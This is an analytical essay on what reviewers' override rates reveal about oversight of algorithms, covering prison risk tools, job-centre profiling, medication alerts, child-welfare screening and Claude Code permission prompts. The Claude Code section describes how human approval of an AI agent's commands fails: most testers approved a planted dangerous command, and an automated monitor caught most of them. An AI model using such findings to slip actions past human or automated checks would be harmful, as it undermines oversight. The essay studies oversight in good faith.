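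According to an official 2014 report cited by AlgorithmWatch, this tool had rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 11% of all the prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, roughly 383 were rated medium or high risk and did not reoffend, and 25 were rated low risk and did, so the rating did not match the outcome in about 41% of cases.

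With an override rate of 5%, validators could have caught at most an eighth of the "errors", which made up 41% of ratings. This does not prove rubber-stamping, because most of the "errors" were probably not correctable. About 18% of prisoners rated medium or high reoffended, compared with about 5% of those rated low, so the tool did separate riskier people from safer ones. But validators could not have known which 18 of every 100 would reoffend, and a medium rating does not predict that a person will.

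The apparent error rate also depends on which ratings count as a prediction of reoffending. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the consultancy Dribia Data Research using the prison service's data, counted only a high rating. On the full 43-factor assessment, the tool missed 72% of people who reoffended violently and gave a high rating to 10% of those who did not. At a reoffending rate of about 5%, Dribia's approximate figure, the ratings would not match the outcomes in about 13% of cases. Neither 13% nor 41% measures how often a careful validator could have seen that a rating was wrong.

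Time pressure is probably not the main explanation for the agreement. Euronews (2024) reports that RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. At two assessments per person a year, 100 validators would each handle about three a week, although they presumably have other duties. It seems more likely that validators agree because they learn little beyond what their colleagues entered. Eticas found that professionals often don't fully understand how the tool works and have limited influence over its results.

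The 95% agreement with the ratings also doesn't show what staff thought should happen to the prisoner. The official told AlgorithmWatch that a high rating does not prevent release and a low one does not guarantee it. Staff could accept a rating as accurate and still recommend against parole.

Some evidence suggests that people are right to move towards this kind of tool. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants estimated the chance that a released prisoner would return to prison within two years, and could revise their estimate after seeing the tool's. They moved towards the tool's estimates, and their predictions became slightly more accurate. Most participants were online workers whose only stake was a bonus payment for correct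 predictions, but the study also included people who use the tool in their jobs.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to the digital-rights publication GISWatch, frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8 and added up the scores. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 predetermined answers. The software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

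If clerks changed few of these profiles, that would be weak evidence that they had stopped thinking. A clerk who had to choose among 22 answers used her judgement before any profile appeared, and could have steered the result then. A clerk who ignored the software and assigned profiles at random, in the same proportions as the software did, would also match it in about 53% of cases, because most people fall into one group. Chance would not explain agreement close to 100%, but a clerk and a program applying the same rules to the same answers could reach it without the clerk deferring to the program.

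It's also unclear what would count as a wrong profile. The profiles were supposed to reflect a person's "employment potential". A researcher could check who later found work, but the profile also determined the training and other help a person could get, so being rated as having low potential might itself have made it harder to find work.

Appeals would have revealed some mistakes, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people had no right to appeal against their profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, studied statistics from 100 job centres, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended that the government introduce a right to appeal. Without appeals, the job centres had few ways to learn the error rate that the rubber-stamp argument depends on.

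### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before many of these actions. Each prompt recommends an action, so a rejection is an override. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively. The company had an interest in that interpretation because it was announcing an automated check to replace most prompts.

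To support this interpretation, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do pay attention to some requests. But a plan contains many choices, and users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently. If they object to a larger share of plans than of commands, they will reject plans more often even if they read both equally carefully.

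The 97% also leaves out approvals that users gave in advance. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The figure therefore excludes some of the least careful approvals.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted error is much more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it, and the catch rate fell during long sessions. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, but they may also have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Users at work might therefore catch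 more or fewer, but 13.6% is low enough to support Anthropic's suspicion.

The approval rate could not have shown that users caught 13.6% of dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, catching all of them would increase the rejection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, and users would still approve about 97% of prompts.

The automated check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested a previous version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of them. The tests used different actions, so the comparison is rough, but the check appears to have caught far more dangerous commands than people did, even though it approved more than 99% of ordinary actions and people approve 97%.

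The experiment also gives some evidence that certain dangerous commands may look harmless to both software and people. The testers rejected 5% of the commands that the automated check missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). Six is a small number, but a company that adds human approval as a second layer should not assume that people will catch the overall rate of 13.6% among commands the software lets through.

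### How many cases make zero overrides suspicious

Ghanem concludes that if tests show a machine makes some errors and its operator never overrides it, the operator isn't really reviewing its output. This is true in the long run if the operator can see the errors, but it can be badly wrong over a few hundred cases.

If a tool has a correctable error rate of 0.5% and a reviewer sees 200 recommendations, the chance that none of them contains a correctable error is 0.995^200, or about 37%. In that case, even a perfect reviewer has nothing to override. Ghanem's rule would therefore wrongly flag about 37 of every 100 perfect reviewers who each handled 200 cases.

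An auditor can treat zero overrides as evidence against a reviewer only if there are enough cases that a competent reviewer would be unlikely to have none. If the algorithm's error rate is e, and a reviewer catches a share h of its errors and never rejects a correct recommendation, the chance of no overrides in n cases is (1 − e·h)ⁿ. The table shows how many cases bring that chance below 5%.

| Correctable error rate | Chance of no errors in 200 cases | Cases needed, perfect reviewer | Cases needed, reviewer who catches half |
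|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

When errors are rare, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of making no overrides if the number of cases is about three divided by the error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, that is 598 cases. But few reviewers are perfect, so zero overrides in 598 cases does not show that someone isn't reviewing. A reviewer who catches half of the errors has a 22% chance of making no overrides in that many cases.

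An auditor can reach these numbers sooner by pooling a whole office's cases. If 100 reviewers handle 200 cases each, the tool will make about 100 correctable errors, and having no overrides at all would be very strong evidence that the office isn't catching them. It wouldn't show whether each reviewer deferred to the tool or couldn't see the errors.

The error rate is itself an estimate. If an auditor rechecks 400 cases and finds two errors, her estimate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The number of cases she needs to judge a perfect reviewer ranges from about 5,000 at the lowest rate to 165 at the highest. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If most come from a faulty data feed during one week, a reviewer could easily handle hundreds of cases in other weeks without seeing an error.

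Zero overrides should be taken more seriously than the table suggests, because people who form their own judgement sometimes override right recommendations by mistake. If a reviewer who catches every error also wrongly overrides 1% of right recommendations, her chance of making no overrides in 200 cases falls from 37% to 5%. Someone who never disagrees with the software, even mistakenly, may well not be forming a separate judgement. To use this, the auditor would need to estimate how often careful reviewers disagree wrongly, for example by having them assess some cases before they see the recommendation.

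Ghanem also recommends seeded faults, where an organisation plants errors on purpose, as in the ICO's mystery shopping exercises. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has a 3% chance of missing five planted ones in a row, but an 8% chance of making no overrides in 1,000 ordinary cases if 0.5% of those cases contain errors. Five planted errors are therefore a stronger check than 1,000 ordinary cases, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers don't recognise them as tests.

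### When deferring gives better answers

An auditor who shows that reviewers are deferring may still be wrong to tell them to override more. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an experiment that illustrates this. In autumn 2021, 292 students at the Swiss university ETH used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that the two sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

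Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than the human ones, although the two sets of estimates were nearly the same. Students who judged each estimate on its merits should have treated them alike, so the difference is good evidence that some students deferred to the model because it was a model.

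Yet the students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. More adjustments of the same kind would have reduced accuracy further.

The rubber-stamp argument fails here because it assumes that reviewers can see the errors. A short profile gave the students little help in telling which estimates were far off. Sele and Chugunova expect the outcome to depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much expertise the reviewer has. A teacher who knew the test-takers might have corrected the worst estimates, but telling the students to adjust more often would not have given them that knowledge.

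## What a high override rate shows: medication alerts and rare events

Benefits offices and prisons worry about staff who agree with the software too often, while hospitals worry about doctors who ignore it. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against rules about dose, age, kidney function, allergies and the patient's other drugs, and shows an alert if the order breaks one. The alert recommends changing the order, and the doctor overrides the alert by leaving the order unchanged. Some alerts stop her work until she clicks a button or gives a reason. Passive alerts are only a line of text next to the order, so she can override one without noticing it.

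An alert is relevant if a competent doctor who knew the patient's record would change the order, and irrelevant if she would keep it. An irrelevant alert is a wrong recommendation, so the doctor should override it. The catch rate, h, is the share of irrelevant alerts that doctors override, and the false override rate, f, is the share of relevant alerts they override.

### Why a faultless doctor overrides most alerts

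Suppose 1% of orders contain a dangerous mistake. The software raises an alert for 90% of those orders (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of the rest (its specificity).

Out of 10,000 orders, 100 contain a mistake and 90 of these trigger an alert. The other 9,900 orders are sound, but 990 of them trigger an alert too. Doctors therefore see 1,080 alerts, of which 90, or 8.3%, are relevant. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). A doctor who handled every alert correctly would change 90 orders and override 990 alerts, for an override rate of 91.7%.

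The software makes few mistakes on any one order, but sound orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to one. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

PPV = sensitivity·b / [sensitivity·b + (1 − specificity)·(1 − b)]

The ideal override rate is one minus the positive predictive value (PPV). The table shows how it changes with the base rate if sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%.

| Orders with a dangerous mistake | PPV | Ideal override rate |
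|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69.2% | 30.8% |

*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of the accuracy of such alerts. One alert warned of a dangerous fall in blood platelets caused by the drug heparin. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 87%, but its PPV was only 2.3%, which implies that about one patient in 280 had the problem. A faultless doctor would have overridden almost 98% of these alerts. Most of the PPVs in the review were between 20% and 40%, so the ideal override rate for a typical alert was between 60% and 80%.

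The next table returns to the 1,080 alerts and compares five doctors.

| Doctor | Relevant alerts she acts on (of 90) | Irrelevant alerts she overrides (of 990) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 90 | 990 | 91.7% |
| Overrides at random | about 8 | about 908 | 91.7% |
| Misses half the relevant alerts | 45 | 990 | 95.8% |
| Dismisses everything unread | 0 | 990 | 100% |
| Acts on a tenth of the irrelevant alerts | 90 | 891 | 82.5% |

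The best doctor and one who overrides alerts at random have the same override rate, although the random one misses more than 80 dangerous mistakes. The best doctor's rate is also only about eight percentage points from that of a doctor who reads none of the alerts.

The doctor in the last row rejects more than four in five alerts and never misses a relevant one, but 99 of the 189 alerts she acts on (52%) are irrelevant. So a high override rate doesn't show that the accepted recommendations are mostly right. This matters most when acting on a false alarm hurts someone. If a bank's fraud team worked like this doctor, it would freeze the accounts of 99 innocent customers and 90 guilty ones, even though it rejected nine out of ten false alarms.

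### How the alert threshold changes the ideal rate

A hospital can lower its override rate by showing fewer alerts, even if its doctors don't change. Many alerts depend on a threshold, such as the level of kidney function below which a dose counts as too high. Suppose the software in the example gives each order a risk score, and that scores for sound and dangerous orders follow two bell curves of equal width. Showing fewer irrelevant alerts then means missing more mistakes, as follows, again for 10,000 orders of which 100 contain a mistake.

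| Sound orders that trigger an alert | Total alerts | Ideal override rate | Mistakes with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,076 | 95.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 91.7% | 10 |
| 5% | 577 | 85.8% | 18 |
| 1% | 158 | 62.7% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 25% | 70 |

With the strictest threshold, doctors who judge every alert correctly override only a quarter of them, but the software misses 70 of the 100 mistakes. Missed mistakes produce no alerts, so a manager who looked only at the override rate wouldn't see them.

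A hospital that considers a missed mistake far worse than an interruption should prefer a lower threshold and accept the higher override rate that comes with it. But this assumes that doctors read every alert, and after seeing too many irrelevant alerts they may start to dismiss important ones too, a tendency called alert fatigue. Suppose doctors read all 577 alerts at the 5% setting but only 80% of the 1,080 at the 10% setting. They would then catch 82 mistakes at the 5% setting but only 72 at the 10% setting, even though the software flags eight more mistakes at the 10% setting.

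Better information can improve the PPV without this trade-off. In one study in Carli and colleagues' review, adding laboratory results and a few other patient details raised the PPV from 12.2% to 23.3%. In another, an alert for falling platelet counts had a PPV of 36% when it fired below a fixed count and 83% when it fired only if the count had halved since the last test. The ideal override rate was therefore 64% for the first trigger and 17% for the second.

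### What doctors actually override

Carli and colleagues cite earlier research by van der Sijs and others in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range in 23 studies, from 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% figure is doubtful because it comes from a hospital study led by the anaesthetist Karen Nanji, and Becker's Hospital Review, in *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, reports that study's rate as 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts.

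Even the top of the range could be ideal for an alert with a PPV of 4%, but it would be alarming for one with a PPV of 30%. At a PPV of 30%, 70 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, so doctors who override 95 must be dismissing at least 25 of the 30 relevant ones, or 83%.

Hospitals rarely know the PPV, so researchers estimate override precision, p, by sampling overrides and judging from the patients' records whether each one was appropriate. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

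Nanji's team also studied outpatient clinics, where doctors and other prescribers saw 157,483 alerts on about two million orders. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that 53% of the overrides were appropriate on average, but the share ranged from 12% for kidney-related alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. The table combines these shares with the override rates that Poly and colleagues list for the same study. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

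| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug not on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, but most overrides were sensible for allergy alerts and bad for kidney alerts. They overrode duplicate-drug alerts far less often than allergy alerts, yet both types had about the same number of bad overrides per 100 alerts. A manager who chose which alerts to switch off by override rate would have started with the approved-list alerts and treated the next three types alike.

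Nanji's hospital study found a similar pattern. Becker's Hospital Review reports that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share was only 2.2% for kidney alerts and 26.4% for age-based alerts.

Two studies of intensive care patients, both led by the pharmacist Adrian Wong, also looked at harm. According to a 2017 summary of the earlier one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, the researchers reviewed over 47,000 overridden alerts, found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate, and identified seven cases in which a drug had harmed a patient. The later study followed patients in 2016 and 2017, and Poly and colleagues put its override rate at 88.5%. According to CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, inappropriate overrides in that study were six times as likely as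 appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. Judgments about whether an override was appropriate were therefore related to patients' risk of harm, although harm was rare in absolute terms.

Even alerts about the most dangerous combinations can be mostly irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. About half of all the alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software looked for drug combinations over too long a period, so many of these alerts were probably about patients switching from one blood thinner to the other.

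### Do frequent overriders have better reasons?

A doctor with a high override rate might see more irrelevant alerts than her colleagues. If so, her overrides should be appropriate at least as often as theirs. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, tested a similar prediction with alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys.

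Cho and colleagues analyzed all 4,120 such alerts from 36 primary care practices over three years. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Forty of the 584 prescribers received more than 20 alerts each, and together they received almost half of the total. The researchers sampled 200 overrides from the 25 prescribers in this group who overrode most often and 100 from the rest, and could judge whether 289 of the 300 were appropriate. The frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the others 78.9%, but the shares of appropriate overrides were similar, at 28.4% and 31.6%.

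Per 100 alerts, the frequent overriders made about 27 appropriate and 68 inappropriate overrides, against 25 and 54 for the other physicians. Their 16 additional overrides therefore included roughly two appropriate and 14 inappropriate ones. This is a rough calculation, since the two groups may have seen different patients and the difference in the share of overrides that were appropriate (28.4% against 31.6%) could easily be chance. But it does not support the idea that frequent overriders were better at filtering out irrelevant alerts. For the diabetes drug metformin, 11 of the frequent overriders' 53 overrides were appropriate, against 14 of 26 for the other physicians.

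The low precision in both groups matters more than the difference between them. If wrongly overriding an alert is as harmful as wrongly accepting one, overriding does more good than harm only when more than half of the overrides are justified. Here fewer than a third were, so by that standard the prescribers would have done better to accept every alert they rejected. Among the 250 overrides by physicians and nurse practitioners, about 36% of those for renewals were appropriate, compared with about 5% (two of about 43) of those for new prescriptions.

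The reasons prescribers enter for overriding an alert are weak evidence of whether they considered it. In Cho and colleagues' sample, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, and the researchers sometimes struggled to find support for this in the records. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Doctors picked "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 37.7% of their overrides. They typed their own reason only 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as a single letter repeated. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, so a doctor who wrote a considered reason for each alert would have had little time for other work.

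### Judging the alert and the response separately

A doctor can be right to override an alert that was worth showing. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, therefore judge the alert and the doctor's response separately. If the alert was appropriate, an appropriate response is a success and an inappropriate one is non-adherence. If the alert was inappropriate, rightly ignoring it is a justifiable override, and wrongly following it is an unintended adverse consequence.

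HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a review of 487 alerts about patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. Doctors initially overrode 400 of the alerts, or 82%, although the reviewers considered 391 of the 487 appropriate to show. Doctors must therefore have overridden at least 304 appropriate alerts, but the reviewers called only 82 responses inappropriate.

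Part of the explanation is that doctors often change the prescription later. They changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, and among drugs that they changed before the patient left hospital, the median delay was 13 hours. A doctor might dismiss the alert while she waits for a blood test or asks a colleague, then lower the dose that evening. The log records an override even though the patient gets the recommended change. Anyone who calculated f from that log would conclude that doctors had ignored most of the relevant warnings.

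The Saudi study shows another way in which both the alert and the override can be right. Two pharmacists judged 307 overridden alerts. They called an alert appropriate if the software had followed its own rules, and an override appropriate if it suited the patient. They found 246 alerts and 244 overrides appropriate, so in at least 183 cases both were. A rule might warn about two prescriptions for the same drug when the doctor has deliberately combined two tablet strengths for one dose. In calculating h and f, such an alert counts as a wrong recommendation, because nobody should change the order. A hospital that measured its alerts only against their own rules would find 80% of them appropriate and blame the doctors for the 95.2% override rate.

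### An emergency department in Seoul

Most of these studies sampled only overrides, so they can estimate p but not h or f. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) also judged alerts that doctors had accepted, in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. They studied passive alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where 374,133 drug orders between August 2019 and June 2020 triggered 39,286 alerts. They chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and sampled up to ten overridden and ten accepted alerts for each. Of the resulting 382 cases, 200 were logged by the computer as overridden and 182 as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records.

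The researchers found that only 28 of the 382 alerts in the sample, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient. They also found that the log greatly undercounted overrides. Many doctors had withdrawn an order when the alert appeared and then placed the same order again, and the log recorded these alerts as accepted. When the researchers counted repeat orders within 48 hours as overrides, the total rose from 200 to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted had been overridden. The new count raised the override rate in the sample from 52% to 92.9%, with no difference in what the doctors did.

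The table shows the researchers' judgements, arranged by what the doctor did.

| | Doctor overrode | Doctor changed the order | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |

The doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, a catch rate of 96%, or 98% if the six undecided cases were also overrides. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, a false override rate of 54%. Because there were so few relevant alerts, the false override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 72%.

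These doctors acted on 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones. They were more than ten times as likely to act when an alert was relevant, so they were not dismissing alerts blindly. The 92.9% override rate alone could not have shown this. The log would have been misleading, because taken at face value it gives a catch rate of 53% and a false override rate of 50%, about what a doctor would achieve by tossing a coin for each alert.

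The doctors still ignored about half of the warnings that mattered, and whether the alerts helped depends on how one weighs the mistakes. If the doctors had ignored every alert, they would have left 28 problems uncorrected. Instead, they left 15 uncorrected and wrongly changed eight orders, or up to 14 if the undecided cases count as wrong changes, for a total of 23 to 29 mistakes. If a missed problem is usually worse than an unnecessary change, the alerts helped, assuming the doctors would not have corrected the other 13 orders without the alerts.

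Doctors who reject most alerts also do not necessarily accept the right ones. The doctors rejected about 93% of the alerts, and only 13 of the 21 to 27 they acted on were relevant.

These figures come from an unrepresentative sample of the department's alerts. Park and colleagues chose drugs with frequent overrides because they expected those alerts to be less relevant, left out interactions between drugs, and took about the same number of cases for each drug, whether it had triggered 271 alerts or 2,125. The share of relevant alerts among all 39,286 is therefore probably higher than 7.3%.

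### What chart reviews can get wrong

Judging overrides from patient records is better than counting clicks, but reviewers don't have the same information the doctor had. They can see what happened after the alert, and a reviewer who sees that the patient's kidneys failed two days later may find it hard to accept that keeping the dose was reasonable at the time. Unless the reviewers in Wong's study didn't know what happened to the patients, hindsight could account for part of the sixfold difference in harm. Reviewers also miss some of what the doctor knew, because doctors don't write everything down. Passive alerts like those in Seoul don't prompt the doctor for a reason, and a doctor may have kept an order because of something the patient told her.

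Sampling only overrides leaves wide uncertainty about how well doctors separate relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. In Nanji's hospital study, doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. Of every 1,000 alerts, doctors overrode 733, about 440 appropriately and 293 inappropriately. Nobody judged the 267 alerts that doctors accepted. If all of those were relevant, doctors overrode 100% of irrelevant alerts (the catch rate) and 52% of relevant ones (the false override rate). If none were, the catch rate was 62% and the false override rate 100%. So doctors dismissed at least half of the relevant alerts, assuming that every inappropriate override was of a relevant alert and every appropriate one was of an irrelevant alert. McCoy and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail badly when doctors act on an alert later.

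Reviewers also disagree with one another. In Seoul, three reviewers judged whether the doctor had responded appropriately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree, if nearly every case gets the same verdict. If two reviewers each call about 92% of responses appropriate, they will agree on about 86% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 means they actually agree on about 90%. But they disagree on many of the few cases that at least one of them considers a mistake, and the false override rate depends on those cases. McCoy and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses.

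Reviewers on other teams agreed much more often. Cho and colleagues revised their written criteria until they agreed on over 90% of 50 trial cases, and then reached a kappa of 0.93. Nanji's outpatient team reached 0.89. Clear criteria make reviewers on the same team consistent, but two consistent teams can still reach different answers. The two studies probably drew on the same clinics, since both covered outpatient prescribing from January 2009 to December 2011 and found that prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts. Nanji's team judged 12% of those overrides appropriate, while Cho's team judged 29% appropriate. The difference may come partly from the criteria and partly from Cho's team sampling only prescribers with more than 20 alerts.

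## Case mix and default settings: child welfare screening

Doctors override some types of medication alert far more often than others, so a doctor's overall override rate depends on which alerts her patients trigger. The same is true of any reviewer whose cases differ from her colleagues'. Case mix is the make-up of the cases a reviewer or office receives, especially the share of hard ones.

Suppose Carla and Dan each review 1,000 recommendations. Both override 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, but 10% of Carla's cases are hard, compared with 50% of Dan's.

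| | Easy cases | Overrides of easy cases | Hard cases | Overrides of hard cases | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 900 | 18 | 100 | 20 | 3.8% |
| Dan | 500 | 10 | 500 | 100 | 11% |

Dan's override rate is almost three times Carla's, although the two override each kind of case equally often. A third reviewer, Eva, has the same caseload as Dan but overrides only 1% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones. Her overall rate is 8%, more than twice Carla's, even though she overrides both kinds of case less often than Carla does.

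### Standardising by case type

An auditor can compare reviewers more fairly by calculating what each one's rate would be on the same mix of cases. If 30% of the whole office's cases are hard, the standardised rate for both Carla and Dan is 70% of 2% plus 30% of 20%, or 7.4%. Eva's is 5.2%. In general:

Standardised override rate = the sum, over all case types, of (share of that type in the common mix × the reviewer's override rate for that type)

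If a reviewer has seen only ten hard cases, her override rate for them is unreliable, because a single override changes it by ten percentage points. The auditor can instead calculate how many overrides the reviewer would have made at the office's average rates for easy and hard cases. If those rates are 2% and 20%, a reviewer with 490 easy cases and ten hard ones would be expected to make about 12 overrides. If she made 24, she overrides about twice as often as her colleagues would on the same caseload.

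The choice of common case mix can change the ranking. Suppose Farid overrides 8% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. If a tenth of cases are hard, his standardised rate is 8.2%, against 3.8% for Carla. If half are hard, his rate is 9% and hers is 11%. Farid overrides a larger share of easy cases than Carla and a smaller share of hard ones, so the auditor would learn more from seeing the easy and hard rates separately than from any average of them.

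Standardising also works only if the case types capture what makes a case hard. If Dan's hard files all involve forged documents and Carla's involve missing ones, a single "hard" category leaves part of the difference between their caseloads uncorrected. The types must also not depend on how reviewers behave. If the office labels a case hard because the reviewer spent a long time on it, a reviewer who skims her files will appear to have an easy caseload. Assigning cases to reviewers at random avoids both problems, because the caseloads then differ only by chance.

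### When the software decides the easy cases

Suppose an office has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, and its reviewers override at the same rates as Carla and Dan. They make 56 overrides, a rate of 5.6%. The office then lets the software decide the easy cases without review. The reviewers see only the 200 hard cases and override 40 of them, a rate of 20%. If the software decides only 600 of the easy cases, the rate is 11%.

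The reviewers are no more critical than before, and the software is no worse. People now review a fifth as many decisions, yet an outsider might read the jump from 5.6% to 20% as more active oversight. Reviewers also no longer make the 16 overrides they used to make in easy cases, so any errors they would have corrected there now stand.

### How Allegheny County screens calls

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The county must investigate reports of abuse. For reports of other problems, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, staff choose whether to open an investigation ("screen in") or close the report without one ("screen out"). Since August 2016 the county has used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them choose.

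A screener talks to the caller and looks up the family's records, which takes about half an hour with the paperwork. The software then gives the call a score from 1 to 20, based on county data about the people involved. If the call concerns several children, the screener sees the highest score. The screener recommends a decision, and a supervisor approves or changes it.

The software sets a default decision for some scores, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override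 either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly. All other calls get a number with no default, so staff have nothing to override.

The county has changed these rules several times. The first version had only one default, a "mandatory" screen-in for calls that scored high enough on the risk that a child would be removed from home. The county introduced the two protocols with a new model in November 2018. In October 2019 it widened the low-risk protocol, which until then had covered only scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12. Investigating a call about an eight-year-old with a score of 9 counted as an override only after that change.

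At the end of October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The page does not mention the protocols, so the thresholds given here are those of April 2024.

### Which calls the rate counts

*Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that staff concurred with 61% of automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018. Staff therefore overrode the other 39%, even though the county called these defaults mandatory.

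Other sources give different figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) excluded calls where staff had no choice, such as those about families already under investigation, and found that staff screened out 34% of the cases with the mandatory flag. The county's 2024 paper cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) counted children instead of calls and covered the later protocols.

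| What the figure counts | Period | Default | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with an automatic screen-in | December 2016 to November 2018 | Screen in | 39% |
| Cases with a mandatory flag where staff had a choice | August 2016 to December 2017 | Screen in | 34% |
| Children under the high-risk protocol | October 2019 to October 2020 | Screen in | 18% |
| Children under the low-risk protocol | October 2019 to October 2020 | Screen out | 19% |

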